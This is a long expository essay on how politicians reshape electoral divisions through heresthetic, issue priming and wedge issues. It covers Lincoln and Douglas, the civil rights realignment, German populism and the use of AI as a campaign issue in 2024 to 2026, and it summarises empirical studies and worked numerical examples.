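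Lincoln's intention is harder to establish. In a famous story, his friends begged him not to ask the question, because the answer would win Douglas the Senate seat, and Lincoln replied that he was after "larger game", the presidential election of 1860. His law partner, William Herndon, doubted that Lincoln ever said this. Burlingame also cites a letter, written around the day of the debate, in which the newspaper editor Joseph Medill and other advisers urged Lincoln to ask a version of the question. Mr. Lincoln and Freedom quotes the historian Benjamin Thomas, who thought that Lincoln probably wanted to widen the breach between Douglas and Buchanan's followers in Illinois. That would still be heresthetic, but on a much smaller scale than Riker supposed.

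Repeating an old question can do an opponent some damage. Burlingame thinks Lincoln wanted Douglas's answer printed across the country so that Douglas could no longer emphasize one thing in Chicago and another in New Orleans. But Lincoln was not introducing a new issue at Freeport, since the two men were already arguing about little besides slavery. Another of his questions came closer to the issue that eventually split the Democrats. At Jonesboro on 15 September, he asked whether Douglas would support a federal law protecting slave property in the territories. The historian Don Fehrenbacher, quoted in Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Jonesboro, Union County, September 15, 1858*, calls this the second half of the Freeport question. Southern Democrats demanded that protection in 1860, and Douglas's supporters refused it.

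Lincoln was also trying to change what northerners believed. At Freeport he asked whether Douglas would accept a ruling that even *states* could not exclude slavery, and told the crowd that *Dred Scott* went a long way towards making slavery national. An Illinois farmer with no interest in Kansas had good reason to care about slavery there if he thought Illinois would be next. Riker calls this kind of persuasion rhetoric, and it probably did more than the trap to make slavery the issue northerners voted on.

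### Why did the coalition break in the 1850s?

Natural selection is a loose explanation of timing because it doesn't identify what changed between 1820, when the coalition survived the slavery issue, and 1860, when it didn't. The political scientist Barry Weingast proposed an answer in his 1998 essay *Political Stability and Civil War*. The North had more people and therefore more seats in the House of Representatives, but every state had two senators. As long as there were as many slave states as free ones, southern senators could block any law against slavery. Slaveholders could therefore safely share a party with northerners, whatever the northerners' views on slavery, and northern politicians who raised the issue could not pass a law against it.

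The number of free states matched the number of slave states for a long time. *Unrestraint Begets Calamity*, a history of the Whig party's journal, gives twelve of each in 1820 and fifteen of each in 1848. The Mexican War then brought in land that no earlier compromise covered, and California entered as a free state in 1850 with no slave state to match it. In Weingast's account, southerners tried to recover their veto by opening Kansas to slavery. This meant repealing the Missouri Compromise's ban on slavery there, which enraged the North and gave the Republicans a chance to win support.

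Weingast explains much better than Riker why the old issue of slavery suddenly became so powerful. But the South kept its veto in the Senate after California's admission in 1850 ended the balance between free and slave states. In 1854 the Senate passed the Kansas-Nebraska Act by 37 votes to 14 because many northern Democrats voted with the South, so southern power did not depend on equal numbers at that point. Weingast's argument works better as an account of what slaveholders feared, which was that free states would keep joining the Union and the South's northern allies would lose their seats.

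Many historians would put less weight on politicians' calculations. Eric Foner, in *Free Soil, Free Labor, Free Men* (1970), took Republicans' convictions seriously. They believed in a society where a wage earner could become an independent farmer or craftsman, and thought slavery would close the West to such people. Abolitionists had been organising since the 1830s, when they sent Congress petitions with hundreds of thousands of signatures. People who escaped from slavery also forced northern communities to decide whether to send them back. Congress had to settle the status of slavery each time it organised a territory, so westward expansion would have kept bringing the issue back even if no losing politician had wanted it.

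The old division was also weakening on its own. Claremont Review of Books' *Storm Clouds*, a review of work by the historian Michael Holt, describes how economic and social upheaval in the 1850s discredited the parties' older issues without supplying new ones. Many voters went first to the Know-Nothings, a movement against immigrants. The antislavery congressman George Julian called it an underground railroad by which Democrats and Whigs escaped their former political masters. For a few years immigration seriously rivaled slavery as the basis of a new party system, which counts against the view that slavery was bound to win. Holt's evidence is consistent with leaders having affected which new issue prevailed, although they had not started the contest.

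### Who moved first on civil rights?

Historians have no surveys of voters from 1858, but the next great change in American parties is much better documented. In the 1930s Republicans in Congress were generally more favourable to Black Americans' civil rights than Democrats were, but by the 1970s the reverse was true. Political scientists call this a realignment, meaning a lasting change in which groups support which party.

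Edward Carmines and James Stimson gave the standard account in *Issue Evolution* (1989). In their model, party elites such as members of Congress and presidential candidates first take clearer and more opposed positions on an issue. Party activists follow, and ordinary voters eventually notice the difference. Some voters then change parties, and new voters choose between parties that now stand for different things. The decisive moment was the 1964 election, when President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat who had just signed the Civil Rights Act, faced the Republican Barry Goldwater, who had voted against it. Like Riker, Carmines and Stimson borrowed from biology, arguing that most issues die out and a few change the party system.

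Eric Schickler, in *Racial Realignment* (2016), argued that the change began earlier than this account says, and below the level of national leaders. In the 1930s, Black voters, urban liberals and the unions of the Congress of Industrial Organizations joined the Democrats' New Deal coalition in the North, mainly for the party's economic policies. As these groups took up civil rights, local Democrats who depended on them did so too. National leaders wanted to avoid conflict with the South, but they could not resist their own northern members indefinitely.

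Earlier researchers had missed much of this because they relied on roll-call votes. Southern Democrats dominated the House Rules Committee and kept most civil rights bills from reaching a vote. Schickler therefore also counted speeches, bills and discharge petitions, which members can sign to force a bill out of committee. Signing one violates House customs, so a signature is better evidence that a member cares about the bill than a vote is.

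The figures for all members in *A Dynamic Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for the Partisan Realignment of Civil Rights Issues* (Xiang and Shiraito 2025) differ greatly depending on whether support for civil rights is measured by votes or by petition signatures. By 1950 most Republicans would still vote for civil rights, but few would make the extra effort of signing a petition. In the Congress of 1949 to 1951, Republicans voted for civil rights 83 per cent of the time and Democrats 57 per cent. But Democrats, even with the southerners included, signed 23 per cent of the petitions they could have signed, and Republicans signed 8 per cent. In 1933 to 1935, 16 per cent of Democrats and 72 per cent of Republicans had signed the only petition. Republicans were in the minority in both Congresses, so a majority party's reluctance to embarrass its own leaders can't explain the change.

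Xiang and Shiraito reanalysed Schickler's data on the House from 1933 to 1973, combining all four kinds of activity and treating each party in each state as a unit. Their statistical model groups state parties that behave alike and lets a party change groups from one Congress to the next. It can detect either a sudden or a gradual change, because it doesn't assume that all the state parties moved at once.

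The results mostly support Schickler. Northern and southern Democrats had almost nothing in common on civil rights by the early 1940s, and northern Democrats and Republicans drew apart during that decade. But the change sped up around the 1948 election, when President Harry Truman's support for civil rights provoked a southern revolt, and again during the civil rights movement. In the South, the two parties took similar positions from the early 1950s until about 1965, when the break between their national leaders disrupted the pattern. Xiang and Shiraito also found that southern Republicans had moved towards southern Democrats earlier than Schickler thought, before President Dwight Eisenhower built up the Republican Party in the South.

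That last finding is less secure than the others. Very few southern Republicans sat in the House in the early 1950s, and there were no civil rights roll calls between 1951 and 1955. In the first of the two Congresses in that period, only 5 per cent of Democrats and 2 per cent of Republicans signed the one petition. The model treats state parties that did nothing as similar, so some of the apparent coalition may only be shared inactivity.

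The dispute is partly about what counts as an elite. A congressman from Detroit was an elite compared with his voters but rank and file compared with Truman. Other scholars look outside this hierarchy. Noel (2014), in *Political Ideologies and Political Parties in America*, argues that modern liberalism and conservatism took shape independently of the parties and then remade them. The political scientist David Karol finds that parties change position in several ways and at different speeds, depending largely on the interest groups in their coalitions. Both accounts allow party leaders less freedom than Carmines and Stimson do, because others have already decided which positions go together.

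### How often does a second dimension matter?

If new issues regularly cut across old ones, voting in Congress should be hard to describe with a single scale. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal tested this in *Congress* (1997). Their method, which Finocchiaro and Jenkins later borrowed, uses a computer to find the positions for legislators that best reproduce the roll calls, without any information on what the bills were about. Over two centuries, one dimension correctly classifies about 83 per cent of individual votes, and adding a second raises this to only about 85 per cent. Guessing that every member voted with the winning side would be right about two thirds of the time.

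The second dimension mattered much more than average in two periods. From the late 1820s to about 1850, members divided over economic policy on the first dimension and over slavery on the second. That pattern broke down around 1850, and when it re-formed, slavery was the first dimension. From the late 1930s into the 1970s, civil rights separated southern Democrats from northern ones, but this time the economic dimension survived. Once conservative southerners had left the Democratic Party, or conservative Republicans had replaced them, a member's position on economic policy usually predicted their position on race.

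A new issue can stop being a separate dimension in two ways. It can displace the old division, as slavery did, or politicians and voters can realign until the two divisions coincide. Once they coincide, the new issue loses most of its power to split a majority, just as flood defences would not have split the council if the members' views on them had matched their views on roads.

These results suggest that heresthetic rarely has lasting success, since only two issues produced a strong second dimension for decades. They are weaker evidence about how many divisive issues exist because, as with killer amendments, roll calls miss the conflicts that leaders keep off the floor. The Rules Committee, for example, kept civil rights off the floor for years. Voting in Congress may therefore look more one-dimensional than its members' views are.

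### A new division in Germany

European scholars usually discuss such changes in terms of cleavages, lasting divisions of the electorate around which parties organise. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan argued in 1967 that western European parties still reflected old conflicts between centre and periphery, church and state, farming and industry, and workers and owners. Under a later definition, a full cleavage requires a difference in social structure, a shared identity based on it, and parties that offer voters a choice.

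Germany's newer division concerns immigration, national identity and ways of life. Economists and others founded the Alternative for Germany (AfD) in 2013, mainly to oppose the rescue of indebted eurozone countries. It won 4.7 per cent of the vote that year and narrowly failed to enter parliament. It then made immigration its central issue, and in February 2025 it won 20.8 per cent.

Olbrich and Banisch (2022), in *The Rise of Populism and the Reconfiguration of the German Political Space*, examined whether the AfD had merely filled a gap in the existing political space. They compared German election manifestos since 1990 by two methods, one using categories assigned by trained coders and the other using topics that a computer found in the text. Both methods placed the AfD on a new dimension. Olbrich and Banisch trace this to culturally conservative positions that had been part of the centre-right's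 programme but split off from the rest of it.

The AfD could draw on several changes. More people had gone to university, immigration had increased, and the Christian Democrats had given up some conservative positions, for instance on compulsory military service. Still, manifestos record what parties offer, so they can't show whether voters were already divided in this way or learned the division from the parties. Recent work on cleavages allows for both, since a party can also give its supporters a new identity.

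### Do leaders make the division or find it?

Leaders matter less in Riker's comparison with natural selection than in his stories. In nature, the environment determines which variations survive. If hundreds of politicians try out issues for sixty years, one of the issues will probably succeed, and whoever was promoting it at the time will look exceptionally skilled. To credit the leader, we would need cases in which conditions were similar but a leader's different decision led to a different result.

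The American South around 1965 comes closest to a case of leaders replacing an old political division with a new one. The two parties there had behaved alike on civil rights for over a decade, and they diverged soon after Johnson and Goldwater took opposite sides. Voters in the region already held strong views on race, so the leaders did not create the conflict, but they strongly influenced which party took which side and when. If Goldwater had supported the Civil Rights Act, white southern conservatives would have had much less reason to become Republicans in 1964.

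Leaders have less power to keep a new division out of politics. For thirty years Democratic leaders had strong reasons to avoid civil rights, and their southern allies controlled the committee that decided what the House would vote on. They delayed the issue, but unions, Black voters and northern members of their own party kept bringing it back.

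## Does making an issue prominent change how voters decide?

A politician who can't replace an old political division may still be able to change how much existing issues count. In the council example, roads and flood defences had the same salience weight, but one issue can count for more than another in a voter's judgement. Priming means raising an issue's weight by drawing attention to it.

Suppose a voter scores each party from 0 to 10 on each issue for how close it comes to the voter's own view. A party's total is then

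*total = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ*

where each *c* is the party's closeness on one issue and each *w* is that issue's weight. The weights add up to 1, so one issue can gain weight only if others lose it. The voter backs the party with the higher total.

### An election that turns on weights

Parties L and R disagree about the economy and immigration. L is closer to 35 per cent of voters on both issues, and R is closer to 40 per cent on both, so changing the weight these voters give each issue cannot change their votes. The remaining 25 per cent rate L 8 and R 4 on the economy, but L 2 and R 8 on immigration. They prefer L by 4 points on the economy and R by 6 points on immigration. If *w* is the weight they give the economy and 1 − *w* is the weight they give immigration, they back L only if 4*w* > 6(1 − *w*), so *w* must be above 0.6.

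| Weight of the economy | Divided voters' total for L | Divided voters' total for R | Election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 5.9 | 5.4 | L wins 60–40 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 5.8 | R wins 65–35 |

Nobody has changed their mind about either issue, and neither party has moved. The swing is so large because all the divided voters have the same tipping point. If their tipping points ranged evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, the same fall in weight would switch only a quarter of them to R, and L's vote share would drop from about 51 per cent to 44. If just as many voters leaned towards R on the economy and L on immigration, R's gains and losses would largely cancel out.

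R has changed the divided voters' preferences in the sense of their rankings, since they ranked L above R before and R above L afterwards. But their ideal points stayed where they were, so in Riker's spatial terms R has persuaded nobody. Körösényi builds on this in his "changing calculus" model, in which leaders compete over the standard by which voters judge them rather than move towards a median voter whose position is fixed.

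Shifting the weights can also make an electorate look more divided. Suppose half the voters stand at −1 on the economy and −5 on immigration, and the other half at 1 and 5. If the economy has a weight of 0.8 and immigration 0.2, the two halves have weighted average positions of −1.8 and 1.8. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, those positions move to −3.4 and 3.4. In *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization*, Ginzburg (2025) proves a general version of this result and argues that it could help explain why supporters of rival parties dislike each other more when divisive issues are prominent.

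### Which issue should a party talk about?

In the example, L should talk about the economy and R about immigration, even if neither answers the other. Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie developed this idea in the early 1980s as saliency theory. As *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) summarises it, parties direct attention to the issues that help them, play down the rest, and spend less effort confronting their opponents' policies.

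John Petrocik's 1996 theory of issue ownership is about which issues those are. A party owns an issue if voters think it would handle that issue better, often because of its record. American voters have tended to trust Republicans more on crime and defence, and Democrats more on health care and pensions. Almost everybody wants less crime, so the parties differ less in their aims than in how competent they seem. The formula still works if *c* measures perceived competence instead of closeness.

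In *Voter Priming Campaigns*, Shaki, Aumann and Kraus (2024) treat the choice of issues as a game in which each candidate has a budget and spending on an issue raises its weight with voters. With two candidates, there is always an equilibrium (neither could do better by changing plans alone) in which each spends everything on a single issue. Because some issues are cheaper to promote, a candidate's best choice may not be the issue on which they have the biggest lead. With three or more candidates in a winner-takes-all race, there may be no equilibrium if they also care about their share of the vote.

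Real campaigns spread their messages across more issues than the model predicts. The difference probably arises partly because the model assumes each extra dollar buys as much attention as the last. If voters tire of hearing about immigration, R has reason to move on to another issue.

### Editing the evening news

These theories assume that attention changes weights. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, tested that assumption on residents of New Haven, Connecticut. In November 1980 and February 1981, they paid people $20 to watch what looked like the previous evening's news on four successive days. They had cut some stories and inserted others from an archive. For example, over the four days one group saw 17 minutes of reports on weaknesses in American defence, while other groups saw extra reports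 on pollution or inflation. Participants filled in questionnaires the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last.

The extra stories changed which problems viewers thought important. In the first experiment, defence rose from sixth to second place among eight problems for those who saw the defence stories, and did not move for other viewers. Inflation was the exception, probably because viewers already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20, which left little room for an increase.

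People can think a problem is important without using it to judge a politician, so the researchers also asked viewers to rate Jimmy Carter's handling of each problem and his overall performance. In the second experiment, the correlation between viewers' ratings of Carter on defence and their overall ratings of him was 0.88 among those who saw the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest. The corresponding figures were 0.63 and 0.42 for pollution, and 0.63 and 0.39 for inflation.

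Each group had only 13 to 15 people, so a gap like the one for pollution could easily have arisen by chance. In the first experiment, one of the three comparisons ran opposite to the prediction. The correlation with Carter's overall performance rose in all four tests, which is more persuasive. Iyengar and Kinder reported further experiments in *News That Matters* (1987).

The Experimental Philosophy Blog notes that priming research in social psychology has since had major replication failures. Those failures give little reason to doubt these experiments, because many of the studies that failed used cues people hardly notice, whereas a quarter of an hour of news about Soviet tanks is easy to notice.

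A political scandal then provided a test outside the laboratory. On 25 November 1986, while a national election survey was under way, the Reagan administration disclosed that money from secret arms sales to Iran had gone to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. In a 1990 article, Jon Krosnick and Kinder compared people interviewed before the announcement with those interviewed after it. Approval of Reagan depended much more on opinions about American involvement in Central America after the announcement, especially among people who knew little about politics.

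Priming depends on more than the amount of coverage. In later experiments, Iyengar and colleagues found that priming was stronger when the news presented the president as responsible for the problem. *Priming Effects in Complex Information Environments*, a study of the 1990–91 Gulf crisis, likewise found day-to-day priming that the volume of news alone could not explain.

### Do voters reweigh issues or copy their party?

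Gabriel Lenz argued that much of this evidence can also be explained by voters changing their views to match their party's. Suppose 200 voters divide equally between L and R, and 60 per cent of each party's voters agree with it about immigration. After a campaign about immigration, 80 per cent do. Twenty people on each side who disagreed with their party may have switched to the other one, as priming predicts, or those 40 people may have kept their party and changed their view of immigration. Surveys of different people before and after the campaign would produce the same figures either way.

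A panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once, can distinguish the two explanations because it records what each person thought before the campaign.

| | Before the campaign | After, if 40 people change party | After, if 40 people change their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current view matches choice of party | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Original view matches choice of party | 60% | 80% | 60% |

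If priming is at work, people's original views become better predictors of their later vote, but if people are copying their party's views, only their current views become better predictors.

Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, used panel data to re-examine four supposed cases of priming and found little evidence of it. Instead, some people learned from campaigns and news coverage where the parties or candidates stood on the issue, then often adopted the position of the side they already preferred. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012) describes Lenz's 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, which argues that American voters choose presidents based on performance, even when they disagree with their policies.

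This is a serious problem for using priming as heresthetic. If the divided voters in the first example behave as Lenz describes, R gains nothing by talking about immigration. R's campaign leads these voters to learn L's position and adopt it, which removes the disagreement R hoped to exploit, and they keep voting for L.

### Evidence since Lenz's challenge

An early version of Lenz's argument persuaded Larry Bartels to redo his own work. In *Priming and Persuasion in Presidential Campaigns*, he studied 6,926 American voters in the six presidential elections from 1980 to 2000. Interviewers spoke to them during the autumn campaign and again after the election, so he could compare how well their views in the first interview predicted their voting intention at the time with how well those views predicted their eventual vote.

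Between early September and election day, the weight of people's original views on issues roughly doubled. More than half of that increase came from the 1988 election, and without that election the rise was a little under 40 per cent. The weights of party loyalty, the candidates' personal qualities and the economy rose by about 17 to 26 per cent. Bartels's estimates can all rise at once, unlike the weights in the formula at the start, which add up to 1. His estimates also grow when choices become less haphazard, as happens when undecided voters make up their minds, so some of the increase may not be priming.

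Even taken at face value, these changes moved few votes. For each of the four factors, the average effect on the result was less than one percentage point, mainly because opinion was fairly evenly balanced and giving a factor more weight helped both sides. The largest effect was in 1980, when Carter lost about 3.3 points because of growing attention to a bad economy, in an election he would have lost anyway. In 2000, voters gave the economy less weight as the campaign went on. Bartels calculates that Al Gore would have gained less than a point if it had counted as much as in earlier years. That is too little to explain why Gore did so much worse than forecasters expected, but he lost Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

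Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, objects that Lenz largely left out people who, in at least one interview, did not name a major party as their choice. After including them, Matthews found clear evidence of issue priming in data from six national elections. This makes sense, because someone who hasn't yet chosen a party has no party's positions to adopt. Undecided voters are also the people campaigns most want to reach.

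Other studies support priming when voters are judging performance or leaders. Hart and Middleton (2014), in *Priming Under Fire*, used a survey experiment to test whether people judge a president by how he has handled an issue in the news, or rate his handling of it according to whether they already like him. They found that people judge the president by his handling of the issue, which supports Iyengar and colleagues' interpretation of their correlations. Takens, Kleinnijenhuis, Van Hoof and colleagues (2015), in *Party Leaders in the Media and Voting Behavior*, interviewed a panel 11 times around the 2010 Dutch election. Coverage focused on party leaders led voters to give more weight to their opinions of those leaders, even after the researchers allowed for copying. Neither result refutes Lenz's claim about policy, since a voter can think a president has handled inflation badly without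 having any view on how to reduce it.

Tesler's *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2015) offers the best way to reconcile these findings. Campaigns tend to prime attitudes that people formed early and hold firmly, such as party loyalty, religious commitment and feelings about social groups. On policy questions, where most people's opinions are less settled, they tend to change those opinions instead. Tesler found this pattern in earlier research and in five new cases. R would therefore do better if the divided voters have strong feelings about immigrants than if they only have an opinion about visa quotas. The argument also fits the American South in the 1960s, where many white Democrats left their party instead of adopting its new position on civil rights.

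A campaign can't easily tell whether it has changed how much weight voters give an issue. In *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, Leeper and Robison found that asking people how important an issue is to them reveals little about how they vote. They examined 48 measures of issues in American election surveys from 1980 to 2008. People who called an issue important gave it significantly more weight in their vote in only 8 cases, and in 12 the estimated difference went the other way. Leeper and Robison also found no consistent effect in an experiment where they randomly assigned positions to imaginary candidates. A poll showing that more people are worried about immigration is therefore weak evidence that more of them will base their vote on it.

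Giving an issue more weight also has no effect if voters don't know that the candidates differ on it, because both candidates then get the same score on the issue. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Still Not Important Enough?*, surveyed 3,704 Americans in August 2020, when the coronavirus was disrupting almost everyone's life. Sixty-nine per cent wanted to require masks in public, but only 39 per cent correctly identified Joe Biden as more supportive of such a rule than Donald Trump. People who had caught the virus, or whose close friends or relatives had, knew less about the candidates' positions than other people. Views on the virus were correlated with vote choice only among the well informed.

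Some of the confusion was understandable, since Trump ridiculed masks but had also called them patriotic. A candidate who raises an issue therefore has to make clear how the two sides differ, and an opponent on the unpopular side can limit the damage by being vague.

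## Which voters can a wedge issue detach from their party?

A wedge issue is one that a party raises to divide its rival's supporters. Its targets are cross-pressured voters, who agree with one party on some issues and with the other party on the rest. For example, a voter who sides with Democrats on health care but opposes abortion can switch to voting Republican without changing either opinion if abortion starts to matter more to her than health care.

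True independents make up less than a tenth of the American electorate, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Most other people who call themselves independents vote much like supporters of the party they lean towards. A campaign that needs more votes than true independents can supply therefore has to look among the other party's supporters.

### How many partisans are cross-pressured?

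The standard account is *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), by the American political scientists Hillygus and Shields. They define persuadable voters as "partisans who disagree with their party on a personally important policy issue", according to a University of Arkansas summary, *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests*. Earlier researchers had often used "cross-pressure" for a conflict between someone's party and their social group, but Hillygus and Shields applied it to conflicts between a voter's party and their policy views.

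The number of voters who qualify depends heavily on whether the issue must be "personally important" to them. Nearly all Democrats and Republicans disagree with their party about something, according to a review of the book on the political science site Good Authority. When Hillygus and Shields counted only issues that people called important to them, the figure for 2004 was 67 per cent. That probably still overstates the number of likely defectors, because Leeper and Robison found that people who call an issue important seldom give it more weight when they vote. A campaign also has to pick a particular issue, and fewer people will disagree with their party on any single issue.

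In the 2000 and 2004 elections, cross-pressured voters were more likely than other partisans to start out undecided, change their minds and vote for the other party. Defections were more common after conventions and debates, and in the battleground states where campaigns concentrated their efforts. Hillygus and Shields also studied Richard Nixon's "Southern Strategy". After Nixon scaled back his support for civil rights and came out against busing children to desegregate schools, disagreement with their party about race became a better predictor of which white Democrats would defect. When Republicans later turned to abortion and gay rights, disagreement about moral issues also became a better predictor of defection.

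The reviewer points out that people who disagree with their party's policies may also think its president is doing a bad job, and Hillygus and Shields did not separate the two motives. Hillygus and Shields calculated that defectors in the 2004 battleground states far outnumbered George W. Bush's winning margin there, but they didn't count how many left each party. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans crossed over, the defections did not affect the margin.

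### Did marriage measures re-elect George W. Bush?

On 2 November 2004, voters in 11 states approved constitutional bans on same-sex marriage. Bush won nine of those states, including Ohio, which decided the election. In the national exit poll, 22 per cent of voters picked "moral values" from a list of seven as the issue that mattered most, and about four in five of them voted for Bush. Many commentators concluded that the marriage measures had re-elected him.

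The election returns provide little evidence for this. Between 2000 and 2004, Bush's share of the vote rose by almost 3 percentage points nationally but by less than 1 point in Ohio. About 3.3 million Ohioans voted for the marriage ban and about 2.9 million for Bush, so at least 400,000 people voted for the ban but not for him. Because the ban was a separate question on the ballot, a Democrat who opposed same-sex marriage could vote for it and still vote for John Kerry.

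In a 2005 article, Hillygus and Shields found that opinions about same-sex marriage had no detectable effect on the presidential vote in the states with a ballot measure on it, once they accounted for party, ideology and views on Iraq, terrorism and the economy. But a 2008 study by Todd Donovan, Caroline Tolbert and Daniel Smith found that the issue counted for more in voters' judgements of the candidates where it was on the ballot. This is evidence of priming, but it doesn't establish how many votes Bush gained overall, because some of the voters primed by the measures supported same-sex marriage.

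Ohio was close enough that nobody can rule out a decisive effect there. Bush won the state by about 119,000 votes out of 5.6 million, so Kerry would have become president if 60,000 Bush voters had switched to him. Surveys can't detect an effect that small. The popular claim could therefore be true, but its supporters have never had good evidence for it.

### What do voter files add?

A wedge issue often divides the party that raises it as well. Suppose that 10,000 supporters of party L agree with party R on some issue, and 10,000 supporters of R agree with L. If 5 per cent of the people in each group who receive R's message on the issue defect, R gains 500 votes and loses 500 with a television advertisement that reaches everyone. With a letter sent only to the first group, R gains 500 and loses none.

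To send that letter, R has to know who belongs in the group. American parties keep databases that combine public records, such as whether someone voted in past elections, with commercial data on magazine subscriptions and credit card purchases. Hillygus and Shields found that campaigns almost never raised wedge issues in messages to a mass audience, but raised them much more often in direct mail. Independents and weak partisans were the most likely to receive such mail. These findings are good evidence of what campaigns were trying to do, but not of whether they succeeded.

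Errors in the database quickly reduce the gain. If a fifth of R's 10,000 letters mistakenly go to its own supporters who agree with L, R wins 400 votes and loses 100. Eitan Hersh concluded in *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) that such mistakes are common, because campaigns rely mainly on public records and commercial data do little to improve their guesses about voters' opinions.

Better data may not help much either. In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin and colleagues used machine learning to choose which advertisement to show each person. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, this targeting was at least 70 per cent more persuasive on average than their other strategies, though mainly for one of the two policies they tested. Using more than one fact about each person did not make it more persuasive. The advantage was smaller when they chose which *policy* to raise with each person,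 which is closer to what a wedge campaign does. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that data AI companies collected during the 2026 campaign will help aim future advertisements at very specific audiences, but on Tappin and colleagues' evidence, narrower audiences won't necessarily be easier to persuade.

Field experiments are even more discouraging. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact in American general elections has an average persuasive effect of zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign put a lot of effort into identifying persuadable voters. A wedge issue ought to work under those conditions, but few campaigns meet them.

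### A test in Kentucky

In the 2015 election for governor of Kentucky, the Republican Matt Bevin promised to abolish Kynect, the state's health insurance exchange, and the Democrat Jack Conway promised to keep it. About ten days before the vote, Endres and Panagopoulos, in *Cross-Pressure and Voting Behavior* (2019), surveyed registered voters by automated telephone call. In the survey, 22 per cent of partisans disagreed with their own party's candidate about Kynect. The researchers divided 3,174 of these people between two experiments, one by telephone and one by post. Everyone received a message that encouraged them to vote and called Kynect an important issue. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group was also told the two candidates' positions on Kynect.

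In the telephone experiment, this information raised the share who intended to defect by about 8 points. After the election, the difference in how people said they had voted was only 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The postcards had no detectable effect on defection.

Some of these voters may have stayed at home instead. Official records suggest that learning the candidates' positions by telephone reduced turnout by about 3 percentage points, or by 8 among people whose age and gender matched the voter file. The smaller estimate is statistically weak, and Endres and Panagopoulos had not planned the analysis that produced the larger one. If the effect is real, a wedge issue can hurt a party without making its supporters defect, although a supporter who stays at home reduces the party's lead by only one vote, compared with two for a defector.

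### Has stronger partisanship shrunk the pool?

Cross-pressure stayed about as common over the decades that Hillygus and Shields studied, but voters became more loyal to their parties. In 2004, 89 per cent of Democrats voted for Kerry and 93 per cent of Republicans for Bush. Good Authority's reviewer calculated that loyalty was just as high in battleground states as elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that campaigns there were detaching many partisans.

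Many people still disagree with their party, but fewer of them act on it. Party loyalty adds to a voter's support for their usual side, so another issue has to gain more weight before they defect. Some voters also adopt their party's position, as Lenz found, and stop being cross-pressured, but others do not. In an experiment described on the LSE USAPP blog (2017), people who supported a ballot initiative felt more ambivalent about their party after learning that its leaders opposed it. Feeling ambivalent is far from defecting, but a campaign may need only a few thousand defectors in a close election.

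### Who raises wedge issues when there are many parties?

In a two-party system, a party can expect to gain by splitting its rival's supporters. This is riskier in much of Europe, where the rival may be a future coalition partner. *Exploiting the Cracks* (2014), by Marc van de Wardt, Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt, examined this problem through party competition over European integration in 14 western European countries from 1984 to 2010. European integration made a good wedge because it cut across the left-right divide, even among a single party's voters.

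They argued that parties which regularly govern avoid such issues because raising one might divide their own supporters and antagonise the partners they need to stay in office or return to it. An opposition party that has never governed has less to lose. The Alternative for Germany fits this account. No other party in parliament was willing to govern with it, so it had no partnership to protect when it campaigned on immigration. But the positions it took were also part of the reason the others refused.

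### Why did parties leave AI alone?

AI looks like a promising wedge issue, since many voters worry about it and the parties had not taken clear sides. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tried to explain why politicians had not used it. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. After answering questions about automation and AI, participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one to protect workers from it, and the balanced one to do both.

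Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows the change, in percentage points, among those who read each statement.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

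The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. The optimistic one, for example, reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. Among those still willing to sign something, people who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to choose a balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that talking about AI reduces both mobilisation and polarisation, so parties that benefit from division had little reason to raise it.

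That conclusion is too broad. An opposition party would most likely use the pessimistic message, which increased demand for intervention and did not significantly reduce willingness to sign. The people who read no statement had just answered questions about AI, so the experiment compared messages about AI and could not measure the effect of raising the subject at all. The politician also had no party. If voters learn which side to take from their parties, as Carmines and Stimson argued about civil rights, an experiment without parties will miss much of the polarisation. The effects on policy views had also disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

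### AI in the 2026 midterms

By 2026, American Democrats had stopped avoiding the subject. *The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about AI or holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. It puts the spending at about $60 million, or $440,000 per race. The group argues that so many campaigns would not have chosen a message that didn't work, because campaigns test their messages carefully. But these tests usually measure how people respond to an advertisement in a survey, and in Kentucky a large survey effect had mostly disappeared by election day.

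One campaign came close to a deliberate trial. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reported five days before the election that the Democratic group Tomorrow Together was spending $4 million on advertisements against four Republican incumbents: Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani in Arizona, Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett in Michigan. All four had voted for the 2025 budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws, so their opponents could attack them for that one part of it.

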